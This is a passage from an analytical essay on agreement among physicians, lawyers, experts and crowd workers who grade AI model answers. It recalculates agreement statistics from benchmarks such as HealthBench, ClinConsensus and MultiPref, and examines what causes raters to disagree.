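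Li and colleagues attribute the low figure to personal preferences about how a conversation should go. The raters' comments partly support this. Those who preferred the plain GPT-4 response often found the other response too long, while those who preferred the other response liked its follow-up questions.

But the disagreement may come mostly from one rater. If 0.167 is the average over the three pairs of raters, the other two pairs average 0.04, or 52 percent agreement. Two raters would then have agreed about as often as the experts in most of the studies above, while the third agreed with them hardly more often than by chance. That rater may have had unusual taste or been careless. Each task had 26 questions, and the raters finished all 104 tasks in roughly 7 to 10 hours, or about 9 to 13 seconds per question, including the time to read the conversation.

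## Professionals grading answers against written criteria

Experts who grade long answers against written criteria don't have to decide how much accuracy, coverage and clarity each count for, as they do when choosing between two answers. Among physicians, lawyers and financial analysts, chance-corrected agreement on individual criteria runs from 0.36 to about 0.6, which overlaps with most of the range for experts comparing whole answers. The benefit is less clear than for crowd workers, who agreed far more often when they checked summaries for listed facts than when they scored them. Someone also has to decide which criteria to list, and professionals disagree about that too.

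### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Arora and colleagues, who built the benchmark, used 34 criteria that recur across many conversations to measure how consistently physicians apply them. The physician sees a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and marks it as met or not met. Suppose a response tells a user with chest pain to see a doctor today. Under the earlier criterion about sending such a user to emergency care, one physician might mark it as met because the user will get help, and another as not met because today could be too late.

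*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one response paired with one criterion. 94 percent of cases were judged by exactly two physicians. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77 percent of judgments and disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases.

Arora and colleagues put agreement between physicians at 55 to 75 percent. That range is almost certainly macro-F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even though "met" is much more common. It closely matches the macro-F1 between physicians that Borgohain and Mariathas report, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. The range can't be the share of matching verdicts, because physicians gave matching verdicts on 77.5 percent of cases overall.

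If two physicians graded each of 400 cases, then at the overall rates they would split on 90, both mark "met" on 263 and both mark "not met" on 47. Together they would give 616 "met" verdicts, and the other physician would agree with 526 of them, or 85 percent. They would also give 184 "not met" verdicts, and the other physician would agree with only 94, or 51 percent. Macro-F1 is the average of these two shares, 0.68. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which evaluates Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, reports a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians on a random sample of 3,000 HealthBench examples.

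When one physician says that a response fails a criterion, a second physician agrees only 51 percent of the time. That is probably the most worrying figure for anyone using these grades to find faults in a model.

The physicians agreed on 77.5 percent of cases. Two physicians who each marked a random 77 percent of cases as met would agree with probability 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. This is lower than the 0.46 for the researchers in the project by Stiennon and colleagues, although the researchers agreed less often before the correction.

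For two graders, the two measures are tied together exactly:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

where kappa is Fleiss' version. Guessing therefore gives a macro-F1 of 0.5, and the published range of 55 to 75 percent corresponds to a kappa of only 0.10 to 0.50.

Arora and colleagues list many reasons for the disagreement. The criteria, conversations and responses can all be ambiguous. The physicians also differ in specialty, risk tolerance and communication style, in how severe they consider a problem, and in how they read the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas later tested several such explanations, and each accounted for little of the disagreement.

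### Two groups of physicians in China

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark built at Alibaba, provides a larger set of matched grades. Each case has 30 criteria, many of them specific to the patient. In one case, a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure has chest pain at night with sweating. The criteria for the response include treating the situation as an emergency and listing warning symptoms early.

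Two separate groups of physicians graded responses by 11 AI models to 250 cases, which gives 82,500 matched decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and the second had 45, all more senior. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 across the models, equivalent to a kappa of 0.54.

The groups marked 51 and 54 percent of criteria as met, so neither was much stricter overall. At those rates, a macro-F1 of 0.772 means they gave the same verdict about 77 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the HealthBench physicians. The chance-corrected figure is higher because guessing would produce only about 50 percent agreement here, compared with 65 percent in HealthBench. Met and unmet criteria are nearly balanced partly because Zheng and colleagues, when building the benchmark, removed cases on which AI models met more than half of the criteria.

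Agreement between the groups varied by model, with a macro-F1 of 0.837 for responses by DeepSeek V3.2, 0.715 for those by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.706 for those by Kimi K2.5. It was far lower for some individual responses. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes reports dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting. Claude's response covered the likely causes and the warning signs, but macro-F1 was 0.253, well below what guessing would give. Many of the disputed criteria required specific instructions, such as a warning not to adjust medication alone or a threshold for going to the emergency department. The response gave general advice, and the graders disagreed about whether that was enough.

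You would get a value that low if one grader marked all 30 criteria as met and the other marked only 10. If the graders disagree on a single question, such as whether implied advice counts, many of their 30 verdicts may differ in the same direction, and those differences won't cancel out in the total score.

Agreement was also low on Kimi's response to a case about a woman with an inflammatory disease of the brain's blood vessels. The response was medically coherent, but the graders disagreed about whether it was clear enough about when to order an angiogram and what to do if she suddenly got worse. Macro-F1 was 0.302 for this response and 0.884 for DeepSeek's response to the same case.

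Zheng and colleagues attribute the low values to responses that are broadly right but leave key steps implicit, which fits both examples. However, different physicians graded different models, and this may explain part of the gap between models. The four models with the highest agreement each had 21 to 31 graders in the second group, while the other seven had 4 to 12. With so few graders, one or two who read the criteria unusually could lower a model's figure considerably.

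### Checking claims in biomedical answers

Marking whether an answer states a given claim should be easier than judging whether its advice is good enough. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) tested this in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* with three biomedical experts with PhDs. Both authors work for the company that sells Redpine Science, which gives AI systems access to research papers.

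AI models wrote 179 questions and an answer key of two to four required claims for each. One question asks how frailty relates to stroke risk in patients with two particular heart conditions. Its key requires three claims:

1. Frailer patients have substantially more strokes than the least frail.
2. The risk rises step by step with frailty.
3. Frailer patients already had higher conventional stroke risk scores, which may explain part of the difference.

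The grader marks each claim as stated, contradicted or not addressed. In the worked example, an AI judge marks the first two claims as stated and the third as not addressed, so the answer covers two-thirds of the key.

The three experts graded the same answers to 22 questions, covering 154 claims. Alpha was 0.53 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.49 on the three-way label. Before the grading began, the company had set minimum values of 0.80 and 0.667 for calling its AI judge adequate. The experts' agreement fell short of both, so Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about the judge's adequacy. This result is more believable than the comparisons in the same report that favor the product, because a vendor has little reason to invent it.

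Raw agreement was probably higher than these coefficients. The AI judge found that answers contained about three-quarters of the required claims across the full set of questions. If the same was true of the answers the experts graded, an alpha of 0.53 means two experts agreed on about 82 percent of claims.

Most disagreements were about whether an answer stated a claim or didn't address it. For example, if an answer says only that the frailest patients had the most strokes, one expert might accept that as stating that stroke risk rises with each level of frailty, while another might want the intermediate levels mentioned.

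Agreement also varied by field, with an alpha of 0.75 for sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology. The immunology figure is based on only 16 claims. The experts had earlier reviewed questions in their own fields, but all three graded this shared set, so some were probably working outside their specialty. That may have lowered agreement, although checking whether an answer stated a claim didn't require knowing whether the claim was true.

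### Law and finance

Agreement seems somewhat higher in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks from the data company Scale AI. Two experts graded responses by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks, with a kappa of 0.589 across all criteria. The same table gives a macro-F1 of 0.813, which is inconsistent with that kappa if both describe the same grades, because it would require a kappa of at least 0.63. The table's macro-F1 and kappa figures for three AI judges are consistent with each other.

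The criteria were designed to be easy to agree on. The experts who wrote them were asked for yes-or-no requirements that most readers would judge the same way, with one requirement per criterion and all the information needed to apply it. A second expert then reviewed and edited each list. For a task about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets during a market shock, one criterion requires at least three numerical early-warning triggers and gives examples of what would qualify. A grader can check this largely by counting, so it's surprising that kappa isn't higher.

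The highest figures come from *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks. Different graders' scores had a correlation of 0.986 with each other and 0.965 with a lead expert's. Because these are correlations rather than agreement rates, the graders could still have disagreed about many individual criteria. The correlation would be 1 even if one grader scored every piece of work exactly 20 points lower than another, and it also rises when the work varies widely in quality.

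Some of the criteria were probably also easy to apply. The graders rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were correct. Most disagreements were about whether a financial model was built so that other people could verify, maintain and rely on it. This suggests agreement was highest where there was a definite answer to check.

Researchers can also raise measured agreement by removing criteria beforehand. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which tests AI advice about hospital patients, compares a senior and a junior surgeon's verdicts only on criteria that were judged suitable and kept. This is a sensible test of whether the finished list is usable, but it doesn't measure how often the surgeons would agree when using the original list.

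The table compares the four studies that measured agreement on individual criteria or claims. The raw rates for Zheng and colleagues and for Dorm and Vesterbacka are calculated from their coefficients.

| Study | Graders | Share met | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, from Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians | 77% | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Two groups of physicians | 51–54% | About 77% | 0.54 |
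| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Biomedical experts | About 75% | About 82% | 0.53 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Legal and financial experts | – | – | 0.59, or at least 0.63 |

### Which criteria should count

All these figures measure whether professionals apply a given criterion in the same way. Professionals could agree perfectly on that and still think the list of criteria left out what matters most, or gave too many points to something trivial.

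Akyürek and colleagues asked an independent expert to accept or reject each finished criterion, and the experts accepted 93.9 percent. This is good evidence that few criteria were wrong or irrelevant, but much weaker evidence that another expert would have written a similar list, because accepting a reasonable requirement is easier than thinking of it. Two lawyers could also accept the same criterion but disagree about how many points it deserves, with one considering it essential (8 to 10 points) and the other a minor extra (1 to 3).

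Financial analysts disagreed more clearly when they had to choose between whole lists of criteria. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) presents a system that writes criteria for grading AI research on financial questions. For 45 questions, three analysts compared its list with an expert's without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the automatic list, and a majority chose the expert's for only five questions. But on the 18 questions where the automatic list was longer, the analysts chose the expert's list in 13 of 54 verdicts, all from the same two analysts. If all three had been equally likely to prefer the expert's list, the chance that all 13 would have come from just two of them is less than 1 percent. One of the two explained that the better lists stayed close to the question. The third analyst apparently didn't mind the extra requirements in the longer lists.

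*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of scoring against written criteria versus comparing answers in pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced legal work at three levels of quality, following instructions on how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced to be. For each of 30 tasks, 51 practicing lawyers either scored the three versions against criteria written by legal experts or compared them in pairs.

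Lawyers who scored the same text against the criteria had a reliability of 0.442. When lawyers compared pairs of texts, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time. A majority is easier to match than a single person, so two lawyers would have agreed about 55 to 66 percent of the time, or 0.10 to 0.32 after correcting for chance. The criteria therefore seem to have made the lawyers more consistent, though the two results aren't quite comparable because lawyers comparing pairs usually saw different versions of the texts.

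Yet the scores were worse than direct comparisons at identifying the text meant to be better. That text got the higher score in 54.2 percent of pairs, counting ties as half, but won 66.9 percent of the direct comparisons. The main problem seems to be that the criteria didn't capture what the researchers had varied. When texts of different quality levels were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Scoring a text also took more than twice as long as comparing a pair.

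There is good reason to doubt that the direct comparisons were more accurate. The better text was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of pairs, so a lawyer who simply preferred long documents would almost always have chosen it. Yang and colleagues tested this by generating new versions of the worse texts that were longer than the better ones. Lawyers had chosen the better text in 70.3 percent of these pairs before the change, but only 43.7 percent afterward. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove a bias toward length, but it leaves little reason to trust the original comparisons as a measure of quality. The criteria were still a poor measure too, since they barely distinguished the texts even when the one intended to be better was also longer.

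Physicians' own answers also indicate how much the choice of criteria matters. Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 of the benchmark's cases, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. This may be partly because busy physicians write briefly and leave out general advice that an AI model would include. But if they had considered all 30 criteria essential, they would presumably have met more than a third of them.

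## Causes found by reading the disagreements

An agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. To look for the reasons, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, read pairs of AI answers that raters had disagreed about and noted possible causes of each disagreement. They found many plausible differences of personal taste and concluded that these, rather than mistakes, cause most of the disagreement. But mistakes would have been hard to detect with this method, and other scores from some of the same raters suggest that disputes about correctness are common.

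### How often the raters split

Zhang and colleagues used two existing datasets of answers to general chatbot requests. One of them, MultiPref, has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by four people recruited through the platform Prolific. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four were crowd workers and two were experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each rater chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as clear or slight.

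Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters per pair. Scale AI supplied the raters, about 1,000 people in the US. They scored each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale instead of choosing between the two. Zhang and colleagues treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, and a gap of two or more points as a clear preference.

A pair counted as "diverging" if raters preferred different answers, unless every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 percent of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24 percent did. Raters clearly preferred opposite answers on only 11 and 15 percent of pairs, respectively.

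The 39 and 24 percent depend on how many people rated each pair, so they aren't the rates at which two people disagree. If 90 percent of people preferred the same answer in every pair, three raters would split on 27 percent of pairs and four raters on 34 percent. HelpSteer2 usually had three raters, and added two more only when those three disagreed strongly. The fourth rater in MultiPref could therefore account for about half of the gap between the datasets.

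Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Like alpha on numeric scores, this version of kappa squares the size of each disagreement, so the values are hard to compare with the unweighted kappas from other studies.

The HelpSteer2 raters also compared the two answers directly. For those comparisons, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 at first and 0.878 in the final data. Only the first figure measures how well the raters agreed, because the researchers calculated the second after keeping the three closest verdicts on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference.

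### Ten possible causes

Zhang and colleagues identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair. The table shows the share of disputed pairs with each of the five causes most relevant to explanatory answers.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | An example from the paper |
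|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | A 356-word and a 53-word answer about choosing a necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list and a set of headings, comparing two styles of hot pot |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Asked to act as a database server, one answer describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, only one of which brings in the Copenhagen interpretation |
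| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | An answer that offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes as a way to find a generator of a group |

One of the other five causes is a difference in aesthetic taste, as when raters compared two poems about refried beans. The other four are disputes about safety, refusals and what the model can do. The shares for all ten causes add up to about 160 percent, so the coders assigned an average of 1.6 causes to each disputed pair.

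These shares are rough. If they come from 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, the 12-point difference for format has a standard error of about 6 to 9 points. The coders' agreement was also moderate. Kappa for assigning exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so two coders probably chose different sets for around four in ten pairs. Alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

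### The necklace question

In the example for verbosity, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The long answer, at 356 words, gives a numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The short one says that it depends on personal preference. Someone who pictures a nervous gift-buyer may want the list, while someone who sees a casual question may find the long answer absurd, and neither would be mistaken.

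But the same split could have other causes. The long answer is also a numbered list, so the raters could have disagreed about format. The user doesn't say who the necklace is for, so the request is arguably underspecified. The raters could also have differed over a fact. Suppose the long answer wrongly said that sterling silver never tarnishes. A rater who noticed would choose the short answer, and a rater who didn't might choose the long one. A coder who also missed the mistake would see only that one answer was 300 words longer, and would record verbosity as the cause.

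A rater without a background in mathematics could easily accept the Sieve of Eratosthenes as a method for finding generators, when it is actually a method for listing prime numbers. The coders caught that error, but we don't know how many others they missed, so 14 and 24 percent are better read as minimum shares for errors than as estimates.

### Taste or error

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to "individual predilections rather than annotator errors". They say that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influence more than 75 percent of disagreements. Some of these may also involve mistakes, because a disagreement can have several causes.

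A bigger problem is that none of the ten causes covers a rater's mistake, such as misreading the question, rushing or clicking the wrong button. The "errors" category covers only faults in the answers, such as invented facts. The coders would therefore have had to attribute a mistaken verdict to some visible difference between the answers. They could nearly always find one, since two chatbot answers are rarely the same length.

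Zhang and colleagues coded only the pairs on which the raters disagreed. Coding the pairs on which the raters agreed would have helped. If 40 percent of those pairs also differed conspicuously in length, finding a length difference in 40 percent of disputed pairs would not explain the disagreement.

Some disagreement may come from unclear instructions rather than from taste or error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates causes in the data, the task and the rater, and counts unclear instructions as part of the task. For example, HelpSteer2's guidelines for direct comparisons tell raters to penalize unnecessary length and, if two answers are otherwise tied, to choose the shorter. But in a sample judgment on photosynthesis, the longer answer wins partly because it "gives additional facts". Two conscientious raters could use these guidelines to defend opposite verdicts on the necklace.

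In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer on several qualities, and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. Before the team tightened its procedures, weighted kappa was 0.472 for correctness and 0.465 for helpfulness. The raters therefore disagreed about correctness roughly as much as about helpfulness, which is some evidence that most disputes were not about style.

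This evidence has weaknesses too. The correctness score also covered completeness, and people can reasonably differ about how much an answer should include. A rater who disliked an answer may have marked down its correctness as a result. The tiny correlation with verbosity could even support Zhang and colleagues, because if half the raters liked long answers and half liked short ones, their preferences would cancel out.

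Raters also emphasized correctness in their written reasons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had an AI model classify 6,618 of these reasons and found that 61 percent concerned correctness or completeness, 24 percent verbosity, and 6 percent stylistic traits such as friendliness. But the guidelines ranked correctness above format, so raters may have given the reasons they thought were expected. The analysis also used only reasons from raters whose verdict matched the overall one, so it doesn't show how the two sides' reasons differed when raters disagreed.

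Researchers could now test this directly by reading both sides' reasons on disputed pairs and checking any factual claims that only one side noticed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues prepared a larger set of 24,698 written reasons, including some for pairs that ended in an overall tie because raters had chosen opposite answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that Nvidia has also released the individual ratings.

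MultiPref allows a different test because each rater judged about 200 pairs. A rater who really prefers short answers should choose them consistently, while careless choices should show no such pattern.

*RE-PO* (2025) assumes nearly the opposite about the same MultiPref disagreements, namely that some raters are less reliable than others. Its training method estimates each rater's reliability, and the paper reports that the resulting models improved. That improvement doesn't settle the question either, because a careful rater with unusual taste would also look unreliable. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) allow for both explanations in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later Nvidia paper. They excluded pairs with large disagreements because the task might have been too subjective or the raters might have missed something important.

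The evidence supports a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues make. Many disputes involve points on which reasonable people could disagree, but nobody has shown that those points decided most of the verdicts.

The claim is weaker still for summaries and expert explanations. More than 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations, and the team removed prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise. Disputes about poems and refusals, which are common in MultiPref, would rarely arise with explanatory answers. Factual errors probably matter more in such answers, since the experts Xu and colleagues hired usually mentioned accuracy when they justified a choice.

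### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

If taste causes much of the disagreement, verdicts could depend on who the raters are. Jha (2026) tested this in *Whose Gold?* with MultiPref's two groups of raters. The two experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, including cases where one chose an answer and the other called a tie. By the same rule, the computer scientists hired by Hwang and colleagues disagreed 45 percent of the time.

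Ties again account for much of this disagreement, since they make up about 26 percent of MultiPref verdicts. If two experts each called ties at that rate, independently of each other, they would have agreed on about 79 percent of the pairs where both chose a winner. That figure would be lower if they tended to call ties on the same pairs.

Jha compared the groups on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and the crowd workers still gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent. In a smaller comparison, between the people who built the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench and experts they had recruited, the figures were 30.5 and 8.5 percent.

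Jha attributes these to the choice of raters, but ordinary disagreement could produce much the same result. Suppose experts and crowd workers were a single population in which two people agree 73 percent of the time, and four of them were split into two teams of two. Among the pairs of answers on which each team is unanimous, the teams would choose opposite winners about 7 percent of the time if errors are independent, and about 11 percent if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which raters choose at random. Excluding ties raises Jha's 9.2 percent to at least 11 percent. A fairer test would compare Jha's rate with the rate for mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowd worker.

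Jha also found that the groups differed about equally often whether the two models being compared were close in average quality or far apart. This is surprising because Hwang and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both found less agreement on pairs close in quality. The models in MultiPref may be too similar to show the effect. Five of the six had win rates within 9 points of each other, and a model's average is a poor guide to the quality of any one answer.

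The models' win rates give better evidence of a real, though small, difference between the groups. Switching from expert to crowd verdicts changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Given the number of comparisons per model, random variation between raters would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point. The remaining variation probably reflects a systematic difference, although the rule for breaking ties could have contributed. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha estimates an 86 percent chance that they would order at least one pair differently if there were ten models spread over the same range.

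The groups also seem to prefer answers with similar traits. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to mark which answer in each MultiPref pair was longer, more formal and so on, then measured how closely the human choices followed each trait. It calculated this as chance-corrected agreement multiplied by the share of pairs on which the raters chose a winner. It also split each group's verdicts into two sets, which shows how much the results vary within a group.

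| Trait of the answer | Experts, two sets | Crowd workers, two sets |
|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 |

The gap between experts and crowd workers on verbosity is several times larger than the gap within either group. Findeis and colleagues suggest that crowd workers may follow simpler rules of thumb. But the experts' values are roughly 10 to 20 percent closer to zero on every trait. The same pattern would appear if experts had the same tastes as crowd workers but called more ties or chose a little more randomly.

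If both groups called ties on 26 percent of pairs, the more verbose answer received about 75 percent of the crowd workers' choices and 71 percent of the experts'. Most raters therefore preferred longer answers, and many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues attribute to verbosity may be between this majority and a minority who did not share the preference.

The choice of raters also affects how good an automated judge appears. Jha had three AI models judge MultiPref pairs, and they matched the crowd workers' verdicts 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts'. The models may favor the same qualities as the crowd workers, or the experts' verdicts may be harder to predict.

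Experts and lay people can differ far more on other tasks. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated emotional-support replies had weighted kappas of 0.80 for how soothing a reply was and 0.69 for how well it reframed the problem. Lay raters' intraclass correlations, which behave much like weighted kappas, were 0.27 and 0.26. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a median weighted kappa of only 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, with the crowd workers giving higher ratings. The paper suggests this may be because the experts had formal training in specific frameworks for empathic communication. MultiPref's experts had graduate degrees, which don't teach a common way to judge chatbot answers. That may be why their verdicts were so similar to the crowd workers'.

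## Causes estimated by splitting the variance of physicians' grades

Coders who read a disputed pair of answers have to guess why two raters chose differently, but with enough grades, researchers can calculate how much of the variation is associated with the rater, the criterion or something else. Borgohain and Mariathas did this with HealthBench's 60,896 physician verdicts. They attributed 82 percent of the variation to noise in physicians' judgments of particular cases, but their own figures support a share closer to 60 percent. Nobody yet knows how much of that share is lasting disagreement between physicians and how much would appear if one physician graded the same response twice.

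### The variance model

If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the verdicts measures how far they spread around their average. Some of that spread exists because some physicians are more lenient than others, and some because certain criteria are easier to meet. Borgohain and Mariathas treat each verdict as a sum:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + residual

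Physicians account for 2.4 percent of the variance and criteria for 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent is the residual, which neither term explains.

Differences between physicians account for 2.4 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points in how often they mark cases as met. The average physician marks 76 percent of cases as met, so a fairly lenient one might mark 82 percent and a fairly strict one 69 percent. Seven physicians had unusual grading records, but removing their verdicts lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

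Criteria matter more for whether a response passes than for whether physicians agree about it. They explain only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagree on a case. This makes sense because physicians can find it easy to check a criterion even when it is hard for a response to meet.

### Tests of possible causes

Medical specialty predicted little of the disagreement among physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas had an AI model assign each question to one of 26 specialties. Physicians disagreed on 21 percent of cases in family medicine, 24 percent in emergency medicine and 25 percent in ophthalmology, and no two specialties differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Physicians also seemed to disagree about as often inside their own specialty as outside it, but that test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's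 specialty from the questions the physician had graded.

The wording of the criterion explained slightly more. Physicians disagreed more when a criterion called for a value judgment instead of a factual or procedural check, but wording and length together explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement. The researchers also tried text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Given one case that split the physicians and one that didn't, a model using embeddings identified the split case 48.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. A model using simple features such as length identified it 58 percent of the time.

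Physicians disagreed most on responses of middling quality, as measured by the share of "met" verdicts, partly for arithmetic reasons. If physicians mark 95 percent of a set of cases as met, two graders can split on at most 10 percent of the cases, because each split requires a "not met" verdict. If they mark half as met, they could split on every case, and graders who guessed would split on half of them. When Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

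The most interesting result concerns uncertainty in the questions. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of HealthBench's questions into three groups. The first group contained questions that lacked information or were ambiguously phrased, such as one asking how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's age. The second contained questions involving real medical uncertainty, where even a full description wouldn't settle the answer. The third contained questions with neither problem.

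| Type of question | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Real medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because the physicians were grading a response rather than answering the question. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a response admits the evidence is unclear. The three groups together have a disagreement rate of 19.2 percent, the same rate as HealthBench's theme on expressing uncertainty. The sorted questions probably all come from that theme, so the result may not hold for HealthBench's other themes.

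The gap between 28 and 13 percent also doesn't prove that missing information confuses graders. A good response to an incomplete question often asks for what is missing, and physicians may disagree about how much it should ask. HealthBench's theme on seeking context had the highest disagreement, at 30.0 percent. Adding the child's age to the question would probably raise agreement, but the question would no longer test whether the AI model asks for it.

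Borgohain and Mariathas understate the effect by calling it modest on the grounds that it explains only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. If disagreement on the incomplete questions fell to the level of the other two groups, about 30 percent of all the disagreements in the table would disappear. The percentage of variation explained could not have been very high, because whether a particular pair of physicians splits is partly luck. Even when physicians as a whole divide evenly on a case, two picked at random will agree half the time. On these questions, a perfect description of every case could explain at most about 38 percent of the variation.

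### How much of the residual is noise

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8 percent residual as the sum of what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call pattern noise and occasion noise. Pattern noise is stable variation in how particular raters respond to particular items. One physician might always want a reply to a worried parent to list warning signs, while another finds such lists alarming. Occasion noise is variation in how the same rater judges the same item at different times, perhaps because the rater was tired on the second day.

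But the model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes real differences between responses. For example, one response might tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, while another recommends an antacid. Every physician passes the first and fails the second on the criterion about emergency care. The difference between those verdicts comes from neither the physician nor the criterion, so it is counted in the residual. Even if HealthBench's physicians had agreed on every case, this model could still have left a residual of more than 80 percent.

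The split rate gives a better estimate of pattern and occasion noise. Two verdicts on a case have a variance of 0 if they match and 0.5 if they don't. Physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so roughly 62 percent of it is within cases. Subtracting the 2.4 percent for leniency leaves about 60 percent for pattern and occasion noise together.

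| Source of variance | Published share | Approximate share using the split rate |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2.4% | 2% |
| Criteria | 15.8% | 16% |
| Real differences between cases | Inside the residual | 22% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | Inside the residual | 60% |

The calculation is approximate because about 6 percent of cases had more than two graders, which gave those cases more chances for disagreement. Using the paper's estimate of 22.0 percent for pairs of physicians lowers the noise share to about 58 percent. The result is still consistent with the chance-corrected agreement of 0.36 between HealthBench's physicians, which should roughly equal the combined share of variance from criteria and real differences between cases.

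Sixty percent is still a lot of noise, but the correction matters to anyone trying to explain the residual, because about a quarter of the residual isn't disagreement.

### Equal leniency and different tastes

The 2.4 percent for physicians measures only how lenient each one is in general, not what each one prefers. So although Borgohain and Mariathas describe individual differences as small, personal taste may still matter.

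Suppose two physicians grade the same 50 long responses and 50 short ones. The first likes detail and passes 44 of the long responses and 33 of the short ones. The second likes brevity and passes 33 of the long responses and 44 of the short ones. Both pass 77 percent, so they are equally lenient and the physician component is zero. Yet they must disagree on at least 11 long responses and 11 short ones, or 22 percent of the total, which is almost exactly HealthBench's disagreement rate.

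Strong tastes of this kind would count as pattern noise, which is included in the residual. The differing weights that Hwang and colleagues inferred for their computer scientists would also count as pattern noise, as long as the experts were about equally generous overall.

HealthBench provides weak evidence of such differences. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician treats each criterion, the criteria's share fell by half and the residual didn't change. At face value, this means about 8 percent of the variance comes from physicians reading particular criteria more or less strictly, over three times the share for general leniency. But a term like this would normally take its variance from the residual. The original model may already have mixed this effect with that of the criteria themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that a different specification would have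 suited the data better. The 60 percent estimate for noise doesn't depend on this, because it comes from the split rate.

### The same rater twice

To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, the same person has to judge the same text twice, ideally without remembering the first verdict. No HealthBench physician did. If two raters disagree on a share of items, and a single rater changes verdict on another share, then

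occasion noise as a share of disagreement = rate of changed verdicts / rate of disagreement between raters

The ratio is 0 if people never contradict themselves and 1 if they contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, in which case there are no stable differences between them to explain.

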